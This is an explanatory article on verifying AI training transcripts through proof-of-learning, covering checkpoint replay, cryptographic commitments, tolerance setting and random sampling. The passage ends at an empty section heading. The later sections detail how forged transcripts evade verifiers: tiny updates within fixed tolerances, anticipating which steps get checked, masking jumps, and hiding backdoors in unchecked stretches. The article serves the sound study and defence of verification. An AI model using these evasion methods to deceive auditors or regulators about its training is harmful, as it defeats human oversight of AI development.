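# Proof-of-learning and training-transcript verification: checking claims about how an AI model was trained

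## What a training transcript records and what it can be used to check

A training transcript is a developer's record of training an AI model: the data in the order the model processed it, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. To verify a transcript, an outside party checks that it matches the model and the computation that produced it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such a record as evidence that a party had done the work of training, to address model theft and untrusted contractors. Later researchers have applied the idea to regulation and arms control, where the stakes are higher and cheaters are better equipped.

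Two parties recur throughout. The trainer trained the model and makes claims about the run. The verifier checks those claims, and may be an auditor, a regulator, a court's expert or another state. (Technical papers usually call the trainer the "prover".)

### One step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, so that the network's outputs come closer to the desired ones. A second function, the loss, measures how far off the outputs are. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random sample of the training data (a batch), works out the average loss on it, and finds the gradient: the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance the opposite way.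 In symbols, step $i$ is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{i-1}} \hat{L}_{i-1}, \qquad \hat{L}_{i-1} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_i} L\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the weights before and after the step. The batch $B_i$ holds $m$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct output $y$. The network is $f$, the loss is $L$, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the update.

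Suppose a weight is 2.00, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The training step changes the weight to 1.95. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the learning rate can repeat the calculation and check that the result is 1.95. Most transcript checking relies on repeating this calculation for billions of weights over many thousands of steps.

Common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, so each training step takes in the weights, the optimizer's internal state and a batch of data, and produces new weights and a new state. Resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, therefore requires the optimizer state from that point. A run also depends on its settings, or hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of loss. The starting weights and the order of the data depend on random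 seeds. A seed is a short number from which a program computes a long series of random-looking numbers, and the same seed and generator produce the same series.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about ten years to perform that many operations.

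### The transcript, and how a hash fixes it

Shavit defined the transcript as $T = \{M, D, W\}$. $M$ is the information needed to reproduce the run, including the hyperparameters, the loss function and the random seed. $D$ is the training data as an ordered sequence of batches. The order matters because the same documents in a different sequence give different gradients at each step and so a different model. $W$ is a series of checkpoints, $W_0, W_k, W_{2k}$ and so on, saved every $k$ steps.

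In practice, $M$ has to include many software and hardware details. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists training scripts, library versions, accelerator type, driver versions, and start and end times among the facts that a trainer can record, sign and bind to a particular model file. The signature establishes who made a claim and which file it is about, but not whether the claim is true.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published an unusually full transcript for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (weights). They released the pretraining data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Three random number generators determine which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source and the order of documents within each file. Their seeds are drawn only from constants of the run, so anyone can rebuild the exact batch that the model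 saw at a given step.

Few trainers will publish so much, and a verifier who receives a transcript in private needs some assurance that the trainer won't rewrite it under questioning. Cryptographic hashes provide this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest edit gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. By publishing the hash of a file, a trainer makes a commitment: the file stays private, but if the trainer later produces an altered version, its hash will not match. (Where outsiders could guess the contents, the trainer mixes in a secret random value first, since otherwise they could hash their guesses and compare.)

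A Merkle tree lets a trainer prove that a batch belongs to a dataset without handing over the whole dataset, which checking a single hash of the dataset would require. The trainer hashes each batch separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a batch belongs under a published root, the trainer provides that batch and the one neighbouring hash at each level. For a million batches, that is about twenty hashes, and the other batches remain undisclosed. Hashes can also form a chain. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) commit at every step to the weights and optimizer state before it, the batch, and the weights and optimizer state after it. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can replace one undetected.

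A commitment shows that a file has not changed since the trainer published its hash, but not that the file had anything to do with the model. Donaghy and colleagues reduce their entire run to one hash, which they say "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. The hash alone cannot prove this, because nothing in it distinguishes a false transcript from a true one. The proof comes from people replaying the steps and getting the committed results.

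### The claims, and who wants them checked

People make five main kinds of claim about a training run.

| Claim | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | A company says that a model on sale elsewhere is its own, stolen | Checkpoints and random choices that only the original trainer would hold |
| On what data | The training text contained no code for exploiting software flaws | $D$ |
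| With how much compute | The run stayed under an agreed number of FLOP | $M$ and $D$, which together determine the arithmetic |
| By what procedure | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up less than a tenth of the steps | $M$ |
| For what purpose | The run served medical research and no military project | No entry; a verifier must infer it |

Shavit listed data, compute and procedure among the properties that a verifier could determine by monitoring training. Purpose is harder to determine because, as Shavit also pointed out, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data. A transcript therefore gives only indirect evidence of purpose, and often none.

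Jia and colleagues had two uses for the transcript in mind. The owner of a stolen model could show it to a court or other arbiter. A model owner who spreads training across hired machines could use it to check that the workers did the job, since a faulty or malicious one could send back wrong updates. Later papers have proposed commercial versions of the second use. In *OVIG* (2026), the owner publishes a full specification of the task, a provider trains to it and commits to the results, and a committee replays a random selection of intervals. The provider gets paid only if every sampled interval passes.

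Researchers also want to check each other's claims about training. Liu and Sharma complain that a reader who doubts a published result must reproduce an expensive training run, in a year when the machine-learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions. They want authors to supply evidence that, for instance, no test questions leaked into the training data.

Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* described rules and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China under which developers must document and report on their own systems, and concluded that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made the same point about audits in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. An auditor who knows what data a model was trained on can target tests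 far better, but the developer could supply a false list.

States want the most from verification, because a government that restrains its own AI industry wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements that already specify verification or enforcement measures in detail. The idea gained support on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprinted the text with a count of 1,224 signatories. They describe companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support international cooperation on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories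 include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their statement names no particular tool. Experts told Nolan that a slowdown would need a neutral party able to verify that it was really happening. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo gave examples of what such a party might check. One is that a training run is following agreed code and data, which is a claim about the run's transcript.

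These parties face different opponents, so a method that works for one may be useless to another. A model thief has the final weights but never did the training, and Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it takes less compute than honest training. A trainer who wants to deceive a regulator carried out the run, has the true transcript, and may be willing to use twice the original compute to produce a false one. Shavit argued that guarding against such a trainer looks strictly harder than guarding against a thief.

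### Three questions

A verifier who receives a transcript has three things to find out. Is the record true? Is it complete? Is what it records permitted?

Truth, permission and completeness correspond to the four subgoals that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets for a verifier, in a scheme adapted from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper deals with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Subgoal 1.A, truth, is to check that the trainer did the training it declared. Subgoal 1.B, permission, is to check that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. Completeness covers two subgoals, because a trainer might use known data centres for undeclared work (2.A) or have data centres that nobody else knows about (2.B). Technical work has begun to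 use the scheme too. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) targets subgoals 1.A and 2.A.

A transcript can be accurate even when the run it records broke the rules or the company left other runs unreported. Baker and colleagues give the example of a trainer who honestly declares data that contains prohibited biological sequences. A company might also hand over an accurate transcript of a harmless run without disclosing a second run on the same chips, and checking the first transcript would not reveal the second run. Shavit recommended that companies voluntarily publish hashed transcripts, but acknowledged that this would not show they had trained nothing else.

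A rational cheat will target the least guarded subgoal. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching one at the weakest subgoal, though they allow that someone could also spread small violations over several. So a perfect test of whether transcripts are true would add little to a treaty if nobody could count the chips. An ownership dispute requires less verification, because the court needs to know only whether one record is true, not what else the owner trained.

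### Why not simply repeat the run?

The most direct way to test a transcript is to retrain the model from the start and compare the results, but this takes too much computing to be a routine check. Choi and colleagues observe that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers together spend on training. Shavit projected that training a model with ten trillion parameters would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 412,000 H100 chips running at full capacity for a year, and the verifier would need a second set. Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers each to replay individual training steps of OPEN-1B, which spreads the expense, but a full audit still requires redoing every step.

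Secrecy is the other obstacle. The verifier needs the data, settings and weights to repeat a run, and these are the trainer's most valuable property. Companies would hesitate to give them to a regulator and would be very unlikely to give them to a foreign government, whose own AI industry could use them immediately. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem only because they had decided to publish everything.

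Shavit raised two further difficulties that would remain even if the verifier had unlimited money and the trainer's full trust. First, small differences in how hardware rounds numbers make repeated runs diverge, so retraining would not exactly reproduce the original model even if the trainer had reported the run honestly. Second, a match would not prove that the trainer's account was true. A trainer could claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training had taken place, and a verifier who repeated zero steps would find perfect agreement. A workable method has to rule out such false claims while redoing only a small part of the run. Jia and colleagues set out to develop one in 2021.

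## Re-running selected training steps: the original proof-of-learning protocol

Repeating a long training run gives a different result each time, but repeating a few steps from the same checkpoint gives nearly the same result. Jia and colleagues' protocol relies on this. The trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run. The verifier picks some of them, repeats the few steps that followed each one, and compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. To pass this check, a thief who has only the final weights would have to fabricate thousands of intermediate checkpoints, each leading to the next by ordinary training steps.

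Such a record is good evidence only if it is cheap to check and expensive to fake. Jia and colleagues express this as two requirements on average cost, counting both computation and storage:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T], \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

Here $C_V$ measures the resources needed for verification, $C_T$ those needed for honest training, and $C_A$ those needed to produce a passing transcript by any other method. If the second inequality holds, anyone who produced a passing transcript used at least as many resources as honest training requires.

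The protocol assumes that a thief knows the model's final weights, architecture, loss function and hyperparameters, and has the full training dataset and may alter it. The only things the thief doesn't know are the trainer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and the noise from the trainer's hardware.

### What the trainer logs

Training proceeds in epochs, each a full pass through the training data. A run of $E$ epochs with $S$ steps each has $E \times S$ steps. At every step, the trainer records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the current settings, such as the learning rate. Every $k$ steps, the trainer also saves the weights. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of the protocol, the trainer saves the optimizer state as well.

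The trainer then encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it with the trainer's own private key. Publishing the signature with a timestamp, such as in a public ledger, shows that the trainer had the log by then. These steps prevent a thief from copying the log or claiming to have published it first.

The trainer can withhold the data until the verifier asks for particular batches, but the log must contain the data's hashes from the start. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could record arbitrary checkpoints and later construct a dataset that seemed to explain them.

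### What the verifier checks

After confirming the signature and decrypting the log, the verifier examines the starting weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, present a genuine transcript of those steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

Trainers usually draw a new network's starting weights from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. It finds the largest gap between the share of values below any point and the share expected under the distribution. The verifier applies the test to every layer and rejects the transcript if any layer's gap is too large to be explained by chance. The trainer must choose the distribution from a public list, since a dishonest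 trainer could otherwise invent one to fit the stolen weights.

Jia and colleagues tried the protocol on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. Both networks trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, or 390 steps per epoch. The test for random starting weights was very sensitive. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing.

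Many models start from already trained weights, which cannot pass as random. The trainer must then supply an earlier transcript showing how those weights were produced. That transcript may also start from trained weights and need another before it, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. A verifier who keeps records of past checks can look up the earlier transcript. Longer chains are less likely to pass even when the trainer is honest, because the chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for each transcript. If ten transcripts each have a 95% chance of passing, the chain passes about 60% of the time.

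The verifier then goes through the run one epoch at a time:

1. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and select the $Q$ largest updates.
2. Obtain the batches for those updates and check them against the logged hashes.
3. Load the checkpoint $W_t$ at the start of each selected update and carry out the $k$ logged steps, which gives new weights $W'_{t+k}$.
4. Compare the new weights with the logged checkpoint $W_{t+k}$, and reject the transcript if their distance exceeds the tolerance $\delta$.

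The verifier checks the largest updates because honest training moves in small steps, to avoid overshooting, while a forged transcript is likely to contain a jump. Jia and colleagues tested this by splicing together two genuine training records. The first came from training a new network from random weights for a while, and the second from fine-tuning the "stolen" model for one epoch, which changed it slightly. The only false step was at the join, where the weights jumped from the new network to the stolen one. The jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and far larger than any genuine update. With a checkpoint at every step, replaying the largest update in each epoch (200 steps in all) was enough to expose it. A random choice of 200 steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including the join.

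Jia, Yaghini and colleagues reported in a plain-language account of the work, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), that checking one or two updates per epoch was enough to catch every forgery they had tried. But a cheat who knows $Q$ can make that many large, legitimate updates in each epoch, so that the verifier checks those instead of the false one. The original paper acknowledged this and suggested adding some random checks. Later attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) exploited both the choice of the largest updates and the fixed tolerance.

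### Setting the tolerance

Numerical noise from the hardware keeps even an honest replay from matching the log exactly. With the noise written as $z_t$, a step becomes

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla_{W_t} \hat{L}_t + z_t$$

The noise in one step changes the gradient in the next, so two runs that begin identically drift apart. Assuming that the noise is independent from step to step and always follows the same distribution, Jia and colleagues prove that the entropy of training grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy here is a logarithmic measure of how many paths the run might take, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. A verifier therefore has to return to a logged checkpoint every few steps, before the drift becomes large.

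The tolerance must be larger than the error of any honest replay and smaller than the distance between models that have nothing to do with each other:

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \varepsilon(t) = d\big(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}\big)$$

The reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two finished models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and batch order. If the tolerance were above $d_{\text{ref}}$, the verifier would accept somebody else's model as a match.

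The table gives the replay errors that Jia and colleagues measured, expressed as fractions of $d_{\text{ref}}$. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. Every replay used the original starting weights, batches and settings.

| What the verifier replays | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
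| The whole run at once | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with software set to avoid randomness | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. PyTorch, the software library used in the experiments, has settings that make some operations deterministic. These settings reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Replaying one step at a time kept the error hundreds of times smaller than $d_{\text{ref}}$. Even with about one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below that of replaying the whole run.

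The tolerance can therefore be set anywhere within a wide range. In their plain-language account, Jia and colleagues set it about two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models, or roughly 0.01 on the table's scale. In the paper, they also suggest using the average size of a few training updates, or using acceptable ranges prescribed by law. Whatever the method, the verifier has to fix the value before checking begins. A suitable value depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpoint interval and hyperparameters, so one that works for one run may not work for another.

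Calibration can take more compute than the check itself, because measuring $d_{\text{ref}}$ requires two complete training runs. That is trivial for a small image classifier, but for a very large model it would violate the first cost requirement unless one calibration served many transcripts.

Nguyen and colleagues calibrate differently and run into a similar expense. They divide the replay error by the distance that the weights moved during the replay:

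$$e = \frac{\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert}{\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_t \rVert}$$

If the trainer skipped a stretch and logged the same weights at its start and end, this score is exactly 1. The verifier trains a separate reference model, replays stretches of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found (or at a small fixed minimum, if that is higher). On networks of up to about 500,000 weights, replaying ten stretches of a submitted run took under 1.5 seconds, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because of the reference run. The method also worked poorly on noisy hardware. For one type of image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the top of that range is not far below the score of 1 for skipped training.

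### Why a thief cannot simply work backwards

A thief has the last checkpoint and wants the ones before it. In ordinary training, the trainer knows $W_{t-1}$, computes the gradient there and subtracts it. To go the other way, the thief must find a $W_{t-1}$ that satisfies

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{t-1}} L = 0$$

The gradient also depends on the unknown weights, and no known formula solves the equation directly for deep networks. A numerical solver has to guess $W_{t-1}$, evaluate the left-hand side, adjust the guess and try again. Each evaluation requires computing a gradient, which takes about as much work as one training step, so undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing it. In tests by Jia and colleagues on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, undoing a step took at least roughly ten times as many gradient computations.

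The thief might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. On LeNet-5, the errors grew quickly after a few steps once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. Jia and colleagues also ran 50 steps of the two ResNets backwards, then replayed the resulting transcripts forwards. The errors were 0.048 and 0.016 of $d_{\text{ref}}$, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest transcripts. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject both forgeries, though ResNet-50's only narrowly. A tolerance of 0.1, which also lies between the honest error and $d_{\text{ref}}$, would accept both. The forged path must also end at weights that look random. When the researchers undid all 50 steps of a model trained for just 50 steps, the supposed starting weights failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on both datasets.

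An attacker could also train a new network with an extra loss term that penalises distance from the stolen weights. The verifier would see that the declared loss contained the final weights before training had produced them.

These results make the second requirement on computation plausible but don't prove it. Jia and colleagues conjecture that running training backwards always takes at least as much computation as training, and they limit the conjecture to numerical equation-solvers. It doesn't cover a forger who finds a way to avoid solving the equation.

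### What a check costs

The verifier repeats $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps and the trainer stores $E \cdot S / k$ checkpoints. For example, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images takes 200 × 390 = 78,000 steps for 200 epochs ($E = 200$, $S = 390$). If the trainer saves the weights every ten steps ($k = 10$) and the verifier checks the five largest updates in each epoch ($Q = 5$), the verifier repeats 200 × 5 × 10 = 10,000 steps, or about 13% of the run.

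The trainer stores 78,000 / 10 = 7,800 checkpoints, compared with 200 when saving once per epoch. The files are small for ResNet-20. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, 7,800 checkpoints would fill 15.6 terabytes, not counting optimizer state. Liu and Sharma consider saving weights this often impractical at large scale.

Doubling $k$ halves the number of checkpoints the trainer stores but doubles the number of steps the verifier must repeat for each update it checks. At $k = 78$, each epoch has only five updates, so a verifier who checks five per epoch repeats the entire run.

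Checking 13% of the steps also weakens the trainer's privacy, because it reveals essentially the whole dataset to the verifier. In each epoch, the verifier receives the batches for 50 of the 390 steps, and these contain different images each time because the order of the data changes between epochs. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the disclosed data that treats every image as equally likely to come up. By that formula, the chance that a given image stays hidden for all 200 epochs is $(1 - 50/390)^{200}$, about one in a trillion. If the run passed through its data only once, the verifier would see just 13% of it.

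### Choosing steps at random

A verifier can instead choose which steps to repeat by lot. This was the approach of a forerunner, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), and Liu and Sharma trace the general technique to work on randomised checking from 1979. If a fraction $p$ of the steps is false and the verifier checks $n$ steps at random, the probability of finding at least one false step is

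$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Each check misses with probability $1 - p$, and the cheat escapes only if all $n$ miss. Suppose that 200 steps in a run of 1,000,000 are false, so that $p = 0.0002$. With 3,000 random checks, the verifier finds a false step with probability $1 - 0.9998^{3000}$, or about 45%. Reaching 95% takes about 15,000 checks, which is only 1.5% of the run. When a larger share of the steps is false, far fewer checks are enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to audit fine-tuning, gives the example of a record of 1,000 blocks, 100 of which are false. A customer who checks ten of them has about a 65% chance of catching the cheat.

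The formula assumes that the verifier can check each step separately, which requires a checkpoint at every step. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the verifier has to replay ten steps at a time, and the chance of detection depends on how the false steps are arranged. If the 200 false steps are scattered, they fall in about 200 of the 100,000 ten-step stretches, and the verifier must replay about 15,000 steps for a 95% chance of detection. If they are consecutive, they fall in only about 20 stretches, and the verifier must replay about 150,000 steps for the same chance. A cheat who can choose where to put the false steps is therefore harder to catch if they are kept together.

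Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on runs in which the trainer had skipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the training and repeated the last genuine checkpoint to fill the gap. When the verifier checks ten random stretches, the formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of these runs should pass. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero, depending on the type of network. In the group with the 49% rate, 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed, 21 of them because the random draw missed every fabricated stretch. In the other run, the verifier replayed the stretch where training had stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the error of 0.58 fell below that run's loose tolerance of 0.65. The formula leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that a false stretch always fails when replayed.

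The same experiments give a reason to replay steps even though inspecting the log would take less computation. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three anomaly detectors on the gradient statistics that the trainer reported. When the trainer had filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, none of the detectors did much better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones.

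Random checks work only if the trainer cannot foresee them, so the trainer must commit to the checkpoints before the stretches to check are drawn. Nguyen and colleagues propose committing at the end of each epoch, drawing some stretches, and deleting the other checkpoints, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. Jia and colleagues had decided against hashing weights, because numerical noise gives the verifier's replayed weights a different hash from the trainer's. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by hashing only the trainer's own checkpoints. The verifier uses the hash to confirm that the trainer handed over the right file, then measures the distance between the replayed weights and the trainer's checkpoint as before.

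If the verifier chooses steps to check after every epoch but the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who has seen the last check can safely fabricate the rest of the run. Giving every stretch of training its own independent chance of selection prevents this. Liu and Sharma do this for individual steps. As soon as the trainer's machine has committed to an update, a value computed from the committed record determines whether the update is replayed, with a probability of 1%. At that rate, 200 false updates would all escape notice about 13% of the time, however long the run. Because the replay happens immediately, nobody has to store thousands of checkpoints. In the main tests, on language models with up to two billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time. But the verifier must trust a protected program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the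 trainer cannot alter or imitate this program.

Random sampling is weak against a single false step. Checking 15,000 steps in a run of 1,000,000 would find it only 1.5% of the time. Jia and colleagues' spliced transcript has this kind of flaw, and looking for the largest jump works much better there. Random sampling is also weak against a trainer who tampers with one stretch to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching that at 1.5% to 12% in their own runs. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* points out that a trainer can also log an unremarkable number of steps between two checkpoints after running many more, with the extra steps using poisoned data. A verifier will discover this only if they happen to replay that stretch.

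## False transcripts that passed, and the assumptions they broke

In 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* presented the first spoofs (false transcripts that pass verification), which took far less computation to make than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues replied in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that these spoofs relied on lenient settings and failed on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every ten steps instead of every 100.

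Several of the protocol's designers replied that they thought the remaining problems were easy to fix by keeping the training data away from attackers. Their next paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, contradicted that view by describing spoofs that work at any checkpoint interval, need no training data and take almost no computation to produce.

The paper also set out the protocol's assumptions, which are that a verifier can repeat any honest update to within a known error, that the updates the verifier checks are representative of the rest, and that knowing the finished weights does not reduce the computation needed to produce a passing transcript. Spoofs have broken the first two assumptions. No spoof has yet broken the third, but nobody has proved it.

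### Reproducibility: tiny updates fit inside a fixed tolerance

Write $g = W_{t+k} - W_t$ for the update in the log and $g' = W'_{t+k} - W_t$ for the verifier's replay of it. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the distance between the two end points is $\lVert g - g' \rVert$, and the original test accepts the update if this is below the tolerance $\delta$. But two short updates can never be far apart:

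$$\lVert g - g' \rVert \le \lVert g \rVert + \lVert g' \rVert$$

If the claimed update and the replayed update are each shorter than $\delta/2$, the test accepts them whatever their directions. A transcript made of very small updates can therefore pass without any training having taken place. The verifier also replays with the settings the trainer declares, and the designers had already admitted in their reply that the protocol cannot verify that those settings are the true ones.

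Fang and colleagues tested such transcripts on the two ResNets from the original experiments, with the tolerance set to 0.008 times the reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$. The errors stayed well below the tolerance throughout. The simulated verifier replayed every update in the run, so checking more steps would not have helped.

Lowering the tolerance catches more false updates but starts to reject honest ones. Fang and colleagues prove that accepting a given share of honest updates requires a tolerance of at least some minimum, and that letting through no more than a given share of false updates requires one no higher than some maximum. If the maximum is below the minimum, no tolerance meets both requirements. Calculating either bound requires a good enough model of the noise for the particular weights, settings, hardware and software, which nobody has. Jia and colleagues had justified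 a single fixed tolerance by assuming that the noise follows the same distribution at every step. In practice the errors tend to shrink as training converges, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* suggested larger tolerances early in a run and smaller ones later.

Fang and colleagues' repair scales the tolerance to the update:

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

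The reasoning is that noise strong enough to reverse updates would prevent the model from learning, so the noise in honest training should be small compared with the updates it disturbs. Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.008, and a logged update of length 0.001 lies at right angles to a replayed one of length 0.0005. They are about 0.0011 apart, so the fixed test accepts the logged update. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit falls to 0.0005 and the logged update fails.

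The rule also limits how much the two updates can differ in direction. The two updates and their difference form a triangle. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference must be the shortest side, so the angle opposite it, which is the angle between the updates, must be less than 60 degrees.

Fang and colleagues report that this setting stopped every attack known at the time, and they show results for the two attacks that exploited the tolerance. To check that it would not reject an honest trainer whose updates are small, they tested a model trained with a learning rate 100 times lower than normal, and it passed in all five runs. But 60 degrees is a generous allowance, and they do not claim that the rule is the best possible. Other schemes also scale the error, such as that of Choi and colleagues, which divides it by the average length of the two updates.

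More recent work sets the limit by measurement. *PoTS* (2025), a protocol for catching backdoors in language models during training, bases its threshold on the spread of the auditor's own repeated runs. *OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, because operations such as capping or rescaling an update can make a deviation look smaller in the weights. The verifier computes the gradients at the logged and replayed end points, using the same batch, and takes the difference for each weight. It then compares the percentiles of those differences with the percentiles found in honest replays on ten types of chip, widened by a factor of three. It uses percentiles because a single overall distance could hide a change concentrated in a few places.

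*OVIG* evaluated both kinds of test against an adversary who knows the rule and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the rule allows. The table shows how often the adversary succeeded against a fixed tolerance on the distance between weights. BERT-large is a text classifier here, Qwen3-4B is a language model and ResNet-152 is an image classifier.

| Steps replayed at a time | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
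|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replays drift further even when everyone is honest, so the tolerance has to grow, which an adversary can exploit. The gradient test kept the attack success rate at 0% in all these settings, but this limit is empirical. *OVIG* covers only deviations that show up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimizer's internal state.

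### Representativeness: a forger can anticipate which steps to check

A good tolerance is of no use for updates that the verifier never replays. Checking part of a transcript is as good as checking all of it only if the part is representative, which Fang and colleagues define as follows. Let $S$ be the set of updates selected. Then $S$ is representative if

$$\lVert g_i - g'_i \rVert > \delta_i \text{ for some } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \lVert g_j - g'_j \rVert > \delta_j \text{ for some } j \in S$$

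If the transcript contains any false updates, $S$ contains at least one of them. The complete list of updates trivially meets this definition, but the protocol needs a much smaller set that also meets it, and a way to find that set with less computation than replaying the run.

Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch doesn't produce a representative set. It selects updates by size alone, whereas a representative set would need updates whose validity is evidence about the others, for instance because they could not have occurred unless earlier updates were genuine. Which updates have that property is an unsolved question about how neural networks learn. The rule is also predictable. Fang and colleagues built transcripts for a verifier known to check five updates per epoch, with five large, genuine updates in each epoch and false ones everywhere else. The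 verifier selected the genuine updates every time, and would have checked false ones only if it had checked more than five per epoch.

Random selection doesn't produce a representative set either, but it removes the forger's ability to steer the check. Take an epoch of 390 steps with a checkpoint every ten, which gives 39 updates, and suppose that five are genuine and 34 are false. The rule of the five largest finds nothing. Five updates drawn at random would all be genuine about once in 576,000 draws. (This assumes that a false update fails when replayed, so it depends on a sound tolerance.)

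As with any random check, the draw has to come after the trainer's commitment. *OVIG* derives it from a hash of the committed checkpoints and a public random value that appears only afterwards. Without this value, a trainer could calculate the draw in advance and keep adjusting a false transcript until the selected checks would not expose it.

Looking for the largest jump works better against a single splice, but it is not dependable by itself. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer might shrink a jump that would attract attention by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one reported. They leave open whether anyone could do this without harming the model.

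### Precedence: are the finished weights any help to a forger?

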